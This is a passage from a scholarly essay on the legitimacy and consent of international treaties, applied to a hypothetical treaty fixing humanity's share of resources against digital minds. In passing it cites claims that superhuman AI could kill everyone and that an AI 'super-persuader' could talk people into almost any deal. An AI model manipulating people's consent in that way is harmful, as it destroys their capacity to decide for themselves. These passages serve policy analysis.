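Defenders of democracy object that the Complex Standard leaves out the most important thing, an equal say. Buchanan and Keohane reply that the standard serves three values behind democracy. Worldwide access to information makes it harder for an institution to ignore some groups' interests. Outside criticism makes its rules a subject of public argument, and giving people reasons treats them as capable of judging for themselves.

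Those are real gains, but none of them gives anyone a vote. Buchanan and Keohane say explicitly that, at least for now, legitimacy does not require everyone affected by an institution to take part in evaluating it. In their scheme, campaign groups do much of the evaluating, and most of the people they speak for did not choose them. A well-funded organisation in Geneva may describe the interests of Pacific fishermen accurately, but the fishermen cannot vote it out if it gets them wrong.

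Christiano, who defends a reformed system of state consent, makes a sharper version of this objection. He accepts that the Complex Standard may give us reason to expect minimally good results from an institution, and so to follow many of its decisions. But he denies that it gives us a reason to follow a decision we think is wrong, and a rule that binds only those who already agree with it has no real authority. Lefkowitz replies with an argument that does not rely on anyone's consent or vote.

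### Doing better by following an authority

The argument comes from Joseph Raz, who called his account the "service conception" because he thought an authority's job is to serve the people it directs. Raz set two conditions for legitimate authority. People must do better by following the authority than by relying on their own judgement, and the matter must be one on which getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself.

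The first condition would often hold for the captain of a tuna boat. He already has good reason not to destroy the stock, because his children may want to fish and other people depend on it. But he sees only his own catch and has a loan to repay, so he is likely to overestimate how much he can safely take. Keeping to the catch limits every year, even when he thinks they are too strict, will probably serve his own reasons better than following his instincts. The second condition explains why an agency very good at matching couples would still have no authority over whom he marries.

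Lefkowitz applies this to governments. Politicians usually know little about people in other countries, and their voters reward favouritism towards their own country, so politicians' judgement of what is fair to foreigners is unreliable. An international rule can be more reliable than that without being excellent, so the bar for legitimacy may be quite low. A government that thinks a rule is mistaken should remember that this belief may come from its own bias. This gives it some reason to comply even when it disagrees, which Christiano said the Complex Standard could not provide.

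Lefkowitz then treats the Complex Standard as evidence. A government cannot easily check whether it does better by following an institution's rules, but it can check whether the institution respects basic rights, applies its rules consistently and answers its critics. An institution that does these things is probably trying honestly to work out what justice requires. One that persistently violates rights, or enforces its rules only against the weak, probably serves some other purpose.

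Christiano raises the case of a deeply unjust state whose subjects may do best by obeying because it will do something terrible if they refuse. It would be absurd to call such a state legitimate. Lefkowitz replies that these subjects have no reason to think the state judges justice better than they do, even if they are wise to obey it. He adds that when people have a duty to follow the law, they owe it to those they would otherwise treat unjustly, not to the officials, so the captain would owe it to other fishermen to respect the limit.

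Authority of this kind varies from person to person. A marine biologist who knew more about tuna than the Tuna Authority might have less reason to defer to its estimates, though she would still have a reason to keep to limits that everyone else was observing. A universal treaty could therefore have much authority over one person and little over another, while ratification binds all states in the same way.

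The service conception also works best on questions that have correct answers, such as how many fish can be caught without the stock collapsing. It is much less clear that anyone can be an expert on how people should live, or on how much a community should give up for a benefit it may not want. Raz's second condition leaves some matters for people to decide themselves, but it doesn't specify which. People who disagree about whether a treaty serves them well will often also disagree about which matters those are.

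### A duty to join

Some theorists think that people and states may be bound to cooperate whether they want to or not. Christiano argues that a state needs an acceptable reason to stay out of a treaty that pursues a morally mandatory aim, such as avoiding environmental catastrophe. *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance* (Stilz 2024) goes further and describes an international body that could make binding climate law without every state's consent.

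Stilz starts from individuals' strong interest in avoiding "alien coercion", meaning coercion that bears no relation to their own judgements and values. She argues that governing themselves as a group protects this interest, even when some members are outvoted. She voted for John Kerry in the 2004 American presidential election, but believed that whoever won under the constitution should take office. George W. Bush's government was therefore not alien to her in the way that a government installed by a foreign army would have been.

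She then uses the domestic analogy, but she does not have to treat a state as a person because she derives a people's claims from its members' interests. On her view, a people's freedom, like a person's, does not include harming others. If rich countries' emissions make small islands uninhabitable, those emissions are not an internal matter.

Nobody can read off exactly what each country owes, though. Governments acting in good faith could disagree about whether to limit warming to 1.5°C or 2°C, whether past emissions should count, and which countries are too poor to contribute. They need a common institution to settle these questions. If a few great powers settled them alone, they would be making laws for everyone else, and treating other peoples as unfit to judge. So Stilz concludes, following Kant, that peoples have a duty to set up the institution together. She gives four conditions that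 would make its authority legitimate:

- It is needed to define and enforce cooperation that morality requires.
- Its laws are at least minimally just.
- A qualified majority of representatives of the world's peoples has authorised it.
- It leaves peoples room to run their own affairs in their own way.

A country may still refuse to cooperate if it has a good reason. A poor country whose only energy source is coal can reasonably insist on burning it until others offer to help it build something cleaner. Stilz's example of an unreasonable refusal is George H. W. Bush's statement in 1992 that the American way of life was not up for negotiation, which did not acknowledge the costs to others. She thinks other states may coerce a country that refuses on such grounds.

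Stilz argues that good results are not enough for legitimacy. If a club of great powers solved the climate problem and imposed its rules on everybody, the excluded peoples would still have a complaint. She compares the club to a benevolent dictator or an occupying army that keeps order and protects rights without representing the people it rules. She therefore disagrees with anyone who thinks Raz's first condition is enough.

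In her scheme, "reasonable cooperator" states give the authorisation. These states respect rights at home and abroad and represent their own people. They need not hold Western-style elections, but there must be evidence that the people endorse the constitution and some way for them to remove the government's authority. If such states withdrew their consent, that would be strong evidence that the institution was illegitimate. Governments that do not qualify cannot block the institution, but others should create special channels for the opinions of those governments' citizens.

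As with Christiano's proposal, powerful states would probably have the most influence over which governments count as reasonable. Kant himself was more cautious about coercion. He thought individuals may force each other to leave the state of nature and live under common laws, but states may not do this to one another, because each already has a lawful constitution.

The duty to join can also justify only as much authority as a shared problem requires, so a climate body could not use it to rewrite members' constitutions. It does not depend on each person's agreement. Stilz says that the objections of some dissenters do not count, including those who reject every workable government and those too few or scattered to form one of their own. These people may have a duty to comply, but they have not authorised anyone.

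### Agreement that nobody gave

The remaining possibility is to ask what people would consent to. The classic version is Kant's test of whether everyone could have consented to a law. In a 1793 essay usually known as *Theory and Practice*, he argues that a law giving one class the hereditary privilege of ruling fails this test, while a war tax that falls fairly on everyone passes, even if the taxpayers think the war unnecessary.

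Kant argued that if a people could possibly agree to a law, its members must treat the law as just, even if they would probably refuse it when asked. This is awkward for anyone looking for a mandate, because on his view a law can be just without the people's actual agreement.

Rawls made the imagined agreement much more precise in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, talents, religion or sex. He argued that people who might turn out to be poor or to belong to a minority would not gamble on principles that sacrifice such people. They would instead choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and only those economic inequalities that benefit the worst off. Rawls thought that a society living by these principles would come as close as a society can to being voluntary, since its members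 would be following terms they would have accepted under fair conditions.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied in a 1973 essay, *The Original Position*, that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose a man does not know that his painting is valuable and would have accepted $100 for it on Monday. On Tuesday he learns what it is worth. Nobody could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have agreed on Monday.

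Defenders of the method can accept this. They see the imagined agreement as a way to find out which terms are fair, and they think that fairness gives people a reason to comply. Rawls later called his version a "device of representation", which models the conditions for a fair choice. But then the agreement itself binds no one. The device may help someone judge whether a treaty is fair, but they would still have to ask people whether they accepted it.

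We sometimes rely on what a person would have agreed to. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious accident victim on the assumption that she would want to live. But he relies on that assumption only because he cannot ask her, and if she wakes up and refuses further treatment, he has to stop. Most adults alive today can answer for themselves. Because people not yet born cannot, the most a permanent treaty can offer them is terms they would have had good reason to accept.

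The answer also depends on who takes part in the imaginary choice. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls extended his theory to international relations by imagining a choice among representatives of whole peoples, who didn't know the size or wealth of the people they represented. His version already lets one representative answer for millions, and these representatives would protect their peoples' independence. Beitz and Pogge preferred to imagine all the world's individuals choosing together, without knowing which country they would live in. They would worry much more about being born poor, and might demand large transfers between countries. The claim that everyone would have agreed to a treaty can therefore be true in one version and false in the other.

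David Estlund has tried to give imagined consent more force. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he describes a flight attendant who takes charge after a plane crash and tells an uninjured passenger to help the wounded. The passenger says that he never agreed to take her orders. Estlund thinks it is wrong for him to refuse her authority, and that he is therefore bound as if he had consented. The passenger does seem to be bound, but the simplest explanation is that he has a duty to help the wounded, and that following the attendant is the best way to do it. If so, the imagined consent adds nothing.

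Suppose a captain campaigned against the tuna treaty and voted against the government that ratified it. If the Tuna Authority meets the Complex Standard, he has a moral reason not to obstruct it. If its limits are more reliable than his own judgement, he has a reason to keep to them. Other countries may enforce the rules against him if fishing fleets can treat each other justly only under common rules and the world's peoples have been fairly represented in making them. If he would have accepted the terms without knowing which boat was his, he cannot call them unfair. All of this could be true, and the Authority might have every right to rule him, but he still would not have agreed to the treaty.

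## Would a treaty fixing humanity's share pass these tests?

No government has proposed a treaty that divides resources between humans and digital minds. But some people who expect very powerful AI have drafted treaties on related subjects, and their drafts suggest who would sign a share treaty and how much say everyone else would have.

### Draft treaties on advanced AI

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI far more capable than humans would probably kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, sets out rules to prevent this. States would ban training AI systems with more than a set amount of computation, and keep large groups of AI chips where inspectors could watch them. The drafters call it an illustration and admit they do not know international law well.

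Only states could be parties. The draft has no article on how states would ratify it or how many would have to, and it gives voters and parliaments no role. A government could even consent to some changes by doing nothing. Changes to the main text normally need every party's acceptance, but if the 15-member council overseeing the treaty's agency recommends one, it takes effect unless a party rejects it within 90 days. The government would know about the request and the deadline, like the board members in Simmons's example of silent consent, but its citizens might hear nothing about either until the 90 days were over.

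The treaty would also affect states that stayed out. Given credible evidence that someone in such a state was building superintelligence, the parties could sabotage or bomb the facilities. The drafters present this as self-defence, which the UN Charter allows. If a court disagreed, a government that had joined only to avoid an attack could argue that its ratification was void, because the Vienna Convention invalidates treaties obtained by an unlawful threat of force.

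The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has published a separate draft treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a council would govern it by unanimous agreement, and at first the only members would be the United States and China. Other states could sign, but those two governments would make the main decisions.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, includes a draft treaty under which governments would together develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and eight other founding countries, including Britain, Japan and Germany, would hold 15% between them. Other countries and companies could buy 23%, though companies would have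 no vote. The remaining 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", mainly those that had not trained the most powerful kinds of AI without permission.

The draft would divide half of that 10% equally among countries and the other half according to population. If about 195 countries qualified, Tuvalu's share would be worth about 4,000 times as much per inhabitant as India's. But the shares would go to governments, and the draft does not require them to pass anything on to their people.

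Countries in good standing that did not join would also receive a commitment to "a fair share of newly-valuable resources". This is the part of the proposals closest to the share treaty, but it concerns the division between countries, and the draft does not define a fair share. Without a definition, the country asking for its share and the countries deciding what is fair could have very different amounts in mind.

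MacAskill's draft has no clause on ratification or public consent. He admits that the choice of founding members is unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything. His treaty would be temporary, and the members would have to replace it within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which introduces this and related plans, also describes a convention that would meet when AI passed certain thresholds. The United States would pause its most advanced AI development for one month while delegates from several countries drafted treaties. The suggested agenda includes newly valuable resources on Earth and in space, and the rights of digital beings, so the convention could plausibly produce a share treaty. One month is usually less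 time than Britain's Parliament gets to examine a finished treaty, which is 21 sitting days.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, offer criteria for judging plans like these. They want everyone the technology puts at risk to receive some of its benefits, including, for example, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They also want governments to be able to make global arrangements much faster than states usually negotiate and ratify treaties, unless governments can slow the technology instead.

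Bostrom and colleagues doubt that consent would keep its present importance. An AI "super-persuader" might be able to talk almost anyone into almost any deal, in which case agreement would no longer show that the deal was acceptable. They suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser.

In October 2025 the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a prominent appeal organised by the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that it was safe and "strong public buy-in". Under this proposal, governments would need public support to lift the ban but could impose it without asking the public.

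Governments' talks are much less advanced than these drafts. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can bind a state. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, whose next exchange was due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The subjects announced for these talks include safety, human rights and access to the technology, but not digital minds.

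### The Complex Standard, part by part

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about institutions such as the World Trade Organization and did not discuss digital minds, so the verdicts below extend their standard. Suppose the share treaty reserves 10% of the world's resources for humans, opens the rest to digital minds, and gives each country's part of the human share to its government. No party can amend the treaty or leave it.

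The treaty would fail the test of continuing consent by democracies. On the day the last state ratified, every democracy that respects rights would have consented, a level of consent few global institutions have had. But the standard requires them to keep consenting, and if twenty parliaments passed motions against the treaty thirty years later, it would still bind their countries.

Whether the treaty meets the test of **minimal moral acceptability** depends on when the share takes effect. The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year, or about $14,600 for each of 8.2 billion people. If humans were limited to 10% of that, they would have about $1,460 each even if governments divided it equally, and in practice many people would starve. If the economy first grew a hundredfold, the same 10% would be about $146,000 each. A fixed percentage therefore protects subsistence only if the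 world is rich enough. The treaty would be more likely to pass this test if the share could not take effect until output reached a stated level.

The treaty passes the comparative benefit test against having no treaty, but not clearly against other treaties. Without an agreement, humans might lose almost everything to faster and cheaper competitors. A treaty that guaranteed humans at least 10% and left the rest open would protect them equally well without capping their share. Only digital minds, and people who care about them, gain from the cap, so whether the treaty is better than that alternative depends on how much their interests count.

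It is doubtful that the treaty would pass the test of **institutional integrity**. Nobody can judge the conduct of officials who have not been appointed, but the design would make cheating profitable and hard to detect. Someone would have to measure the world's resources every year. If governments left out a fifth of the total, perhaps energy collected in orbit or used in secret data centres, the supposed 10% would really be 8%. The UN's Oil-for-Food programme suggests that oversight can fail even when officials are tracking something as easy to measure as barrels of oil.

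The treaty would fail the test of information and openness to challenge. Its agency could publish its accounts, hear complaints and let independent auditors check its figures, but critics also need to be able to challenge the institution's goals. Even if they proved that 10% was far too much or far too little, nobody would have the power to change it. States would have chosen the figure when people knew least about what digital minds are like and how many there would be.

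Buchanan and Keohane's Complex Standard lets an institution make up for weakness on one criterion with strength on others, so the treaty could still be legitimate if it were the only thing preventing mass starvation. That would be a weak basis for a permanent treaty, which would stay the same even if the danger passed or a better plan appeared. Buchanan and Keohane also intended the standard for bodies with less power than governments. An agency that divides all the world's resources comes close to governing, and might need a stronger justification than the standard provides.

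### Protecting a share from revision

The treaty fails the consent and openness tests because it is permanent, but its permanence would also make the share valuable. The parties could instead review it every three years, as *If Anyone Builds It* proposes for its own treaty. But if humans had a 2% chance of losing their share at each review, the chance that they still had it after 50 reviews, or 150 years, would be about 36%.

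The risk could build up much faster if digital minds run at high speed. Bostrom and Shulman observe that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property were as frequent on a digital timescale as they have been in history, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in an ordinary lifetime. A mind running a thousand times as fast as a human's would live through a century in 37 days. They conclude that human security requires extremely stable protections. They also warn against making too many permanent choices early, especially choices that could remove people's desire to reverse them.

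Both pieces of advice make sense because different sides would be vulnerable at different times. The first digital minds would probably belong to companies or governments, which could copy them, alter them or switch them off. They would need protection from a human majority that wanted to take back their resources. Later, humans might be the vulnerable side because they were fewer and slower than digital minds. A permanent share would protect each side while it was weak, but it would require fixing a number before anyone had good evidence for it.

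A treaty could permanently guarantee humanity a modest minimum share and leave the rest for later decisions. Germany's constitution similarly forbids any amendment that touches the principle of human dignity but lets parliament change most other provisions by a two-thirds majority. *How to make the future better*, an essay that discusses space resources, suggests rules that are temporary or that apply only after some event, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. The division of most resources could also wait until digital minds existed and could argue for themselves.

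Waiting would leave the people who turn out to be powerful with less reason to share. Bostrom and colleagues compare the present to Rawls's veil of ignorance. Nobody knows exactly when, where or by whom the most advanced AI will be built, so most countries and people would benefit from a kind of insurance that redistributes some of the gains. This is a strong reason to agree on the minimum early, but a weaker reason to divide everything, because the same ignorance makes it hard to choose a sensible fraction.

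Someone would also have to enforce the unchangeable minimum against parties that had become much stronger. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less sophisticated party could design an AI to enforce the treaty and the more sophisticated party could inspect it, which makes it less likely that the more sophisticated party hides a trick in the system. They add that this would fail if the less sophisticated party could not build a capable enough system. Humans would therefore have to build their enforcer while they were still able to.

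### Does a floor need less consent than a ceiling?

A woman's uncle may pay money into her bank account without asking her, but he needs her permission to take any out. By the same reasoning, a treaty that only guarantees people something should need less consent than one that gives up their claims. If so, a government with little or no authority from its people might still be able to accept a guaranteed minimum for them.

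The Vienna Convention's rules on states outside a treaty similarly distinguish rights from obligations, as does the Court of Justice's test for Western Sahara. Under that test, judges may presume a people's consent to an agreement that imposes no obligation on them and brings them a specific, verifiable benefit. The EU's agreements with Morocco failed this test because the Sahrawi people received no such benefit, but a guaranteed income paid to every person could pass. People could check whether the money had arrived, and anyone who objected could leave it unspent.

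The argument works for people who receive the guarantee but not for those who pay for it. Paying everyone on earth $3 a day, roughly the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, would cost about $9 trillion a year, or 7.5% of the world economy. Taxpayers in rich countries would carry a real obligation, so nobody could presume their consent from a benefit. Their governments would need the ordinary authority to tax them. Democracies have that authority, and Christiano's duty to relieve severe poverty would support it.

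Economic growth could make this burden much lighter. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output would pay everybody $40,000 a year once the economy was 50 to 75 times its size in 2017. They think the most important thing in such a rich world would be to make sure the powerful give something. Giving 0.1% rather than nothing could decide whether billions of people live well, while giving 10% rather than 1% might matter much less.

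The argument from presumed consent does not cover the share treaty, because a fixed share is both a minimum and a maximum. A share of 10% protects humans from ending up with 5% but also prevents them from having 50%. A government that ratified the treaty would be both accepting a benefit for its people and giving up their claim to a larger share.

Whether the combination benefits humans depends on what it is compared with. A supporter might compare it with a forecast in which digital minds take everything, so that humans gain 10%, but compared with their present legal position, humans lose any claim to 90%. The Court of Justice started from the Sahrawi people's right to their own resources and asked what they received in return, and common Article 1 of the human rights covenants likewise gives peoples the right to dispose of their wealth. From that starting point, it is hard to say that the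 treaty only benefits humans. Digital minds may produce most of the new wealth and may deserve much of it, but that is an argument that the split is fair, not evidence that anyone consented to it.

People who agree about the facts could still reasonably disagree about the offer. Suppose everyone believes that without a treaty, humans are equally likely to end up with 2% of resources or 40%. Someone who cared only about the average would reject a guaranteed 10%, because the average is 21%. Someone who thought each doubling of resources equally valuable would accept any guarantee above about 8.9%, the geometric mean of 2% and 40%. A government cannot tell from the benefit alone which of these people it represents, so it would have to ask them.

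A treaty can also turn a minimum share into a maximum without saying so. If it promised humans "at least 10%" but gave digital minds permanent ownership of the other 90%, humans could get more only by buying it from them. To set only a minimum, a treaty would have to leave the rest unassigned or assign it for a limited time.

### Why this treaty is harder than ozone or climate

Governments have bound almost everyone through the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and few people mind that nobody asked them personally whether factories should stop making ozone-destroying chemicals. States adopted the protocol in 1987, every UN member had ratified it by 2009, and it has worked well. A share treaty would differ from it in several ways.

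- **Reversibility.** Parties to the Montreal Protocol can adjust its limits by a two-thirds vote, and any party can leave at a year's notice once it has been bound for four years. The Paris Agreement on climate change asks countries for new targets every five years, and the United States has left it twice. If the ozone rules had been a mistake, factories could have started making the chemicals again. Once billions of digital minds depended on their share, taking it back might mean ending their lives. It would be easier to start with a small digital share and increase it than to correct one that was too large.
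- **People not yet born.** The ozone treaty also affects future generations, mainly by protecting them from skin cancer. The share treaty would dispose of what they might otherwise inherit. If the human population doubled, each person's part of a fixed fraction would fall by half, and those extra people would have had no say. Even the meaning of "humanity" is unsettled. Bostrom and Shulman think it very plausible that past generations should count too, perhaps with more than 1% of humanity's allocation set aside for them, to carry out their wishes for example.
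- **Governments with a stake.** In Forethought's plan, governments would hold shares in the AI project and vote on which countries deserved its benefits. State-backed funds already invest in AI companies, as Abu Dhabi's MGX has in OpenAI. If digital minds were legally property, resources reserved for them would be controlled by their owners. A government with millions of digital workers could give up 90% of its people's claim and keep control of much of it.
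- **Payment to states.** A treaty that cuts pollution benefits everyone under the ozone layer, whatever their governments are like. Money passes through someone's hands. A ruler who can already sell his country's oil and keep the proceeds could do the same with its part of humanity's share. Paying people directly is possible, and Alaska has sent its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982.

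The conflict of interest is especially serious if governments are trustees, as Waldron argues. In trust law, a trustee who buys the trust's property for himself can usually be made to give it back unless the beneficiaries agreed after learning all the facts. Ministers whose government would profit from the digital share are in a similar position, even if they are honest and won a free election. The stronger that interest is, the less a ratification without a direct popular vote should count as citizens' consent.

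### Beings who sign nothing

Digital minds would have to live under the share treaty without having had any part in making it. Buchanan and Keohane's list of basic rights is for humans, but their worry that democracies neglect foreigners applies to any being whose life can go well or badly. A digital mind that could suffer would be in a worse position than most foreigners, who at least have governments of their own.

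Buchanan and Keohane's remedy would help digital minds less, because outside critics can ask a displaced farmer what happened to her but cannot ask minds that do not exist yet. Asking those that do exist might prove little. Bostrom and Shulman think that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it, but that its consent is not a reliable protection, because its makers could design it to agree or make enormous numbers of copies of one unusually compliant individual. A company could in principle produce a billion digital minds that sincerely approved of the treaty, whereas a dictator who frightens his people or keeps them ignorant still cannot create new citizens who like him.

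Digital minds can have no voice in a treaty made before they exist, but by the time they exist, AI systems may be so persuasive that human consent has also become unreliable. Bostrom and colleagues' idea of an AI adviser for each person would help only if people could trust the adviser, whose makers might have an interest in the result. A treaty could reduce the timing problem by letting humans settle their own minimum share early and leaving the larger division to a later conference with independent representatives of digital minds.

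Some duties to digital minds do not depend on their consent. One is to prevent cruelty, which Bostrom and colleagues fear could go unnoticed because a digital mind may have no face or voice to show its distress. Guaranteeing subsistence is more difficult, because nobody could promise to support every copy that someone might make. The promise would have to come with limits on creating copies. Bostrom and colleagues mention a rule requiring anyone who creates a new mind to first set aside enough money to give it an adequate life. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest storing early AIs that humans had restricted for safety, so that society could compensate them later. A share treaty could similarly hold resources in trust for digital minds until they could claim them.

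### Two drafts compared

Suppose a conference is considering two treaties. The first is the permanent treaty already tested, which gives humans 10%, paid to governments in proportion to population. The second guarantees each person a minimum income, paid into their own account, and assigns no other resources to anyone. The minimum starts at $3 a day. At a review every ten years, states vote on whether to reaffirm the treaty and whether to raise the minimum. They may not lower it, but a state can leave after a review and stop contributing.

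| Test | Permanent fraction paid to governments | Minimum owed to each person, with reaffirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Binds states in law | Passes, permanently | Passes, until a state leaves |
| Democracies continue to consent | Fails, since later objections have no effect | Passes if parliaments or voters decide at each review |
| Basic rights | Fails if it takes effect while the economy is small | Passes for humans, but needs added protection for digital minds |
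| Comparative benefit | Doubtful, since a floor alone would protect humans as well | Passes for humans, if states keep paying |
| Integrity | Doubtful, since governments measure the total and hold the money | Better, since people can see whether they were paid |
| Openness to challenge | Fails, since nobody can change the fraction | Passes |
| Consent presumed from benefit | Fails, since people give up a claim | Passes for recipients, but not for those who pay |
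| Security for the weaker side | Strong if someone can enforce it | Weaker, since rich states may leave |
| Mandate from every person | Fails | Fails |

The second draft does better on most tests but could leave people with less money. In an economy a hundred times as large as today's, the first draft would provide $146,000 a year for each person. If reviews had raised the second draft's minimum to $20,000, it would cost 1.4% of world output and pay each person about a seventh as much. A citizen of a well-run democracy might sensibly prefer the first draft, but someone whose ruler kept the money under it would be far better off with the second.

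The second draft's main weakness is security. The states that contributed most would gain least from staying, and if digital minds came to dominate the economy, humans might have no way to make the minds or their owners keep paying. The conference could make the payments more secure by asking states to put productive assets into a common fund at the start, before anyone knows which countries will be rich. The fund could keep paying after some founders had left. But this would make the commitment harder to reverse, and contributors would need a clear mandate from their citizens to give up the assets.

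The second draft would also have to define a person. If a human could one day copy his mind into a computer, he might create a thousand copies and claim a thousand incomes. For a similar problem with elections, Bostrom and colleagues describe a system in which a voter who creates another eligible being shares his voting power with it. The treaty could likewise split one payment among a person and his copies. This would be harsh on copies who could not live on a fraction of the payment, so their maker would need to provide for them first.

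Governments would have their own reason to prefer the first text, because it gives them a permanent income, while the second pays that income directly to their citizens. This reason would be strongest for rulers with the least authority from their people.
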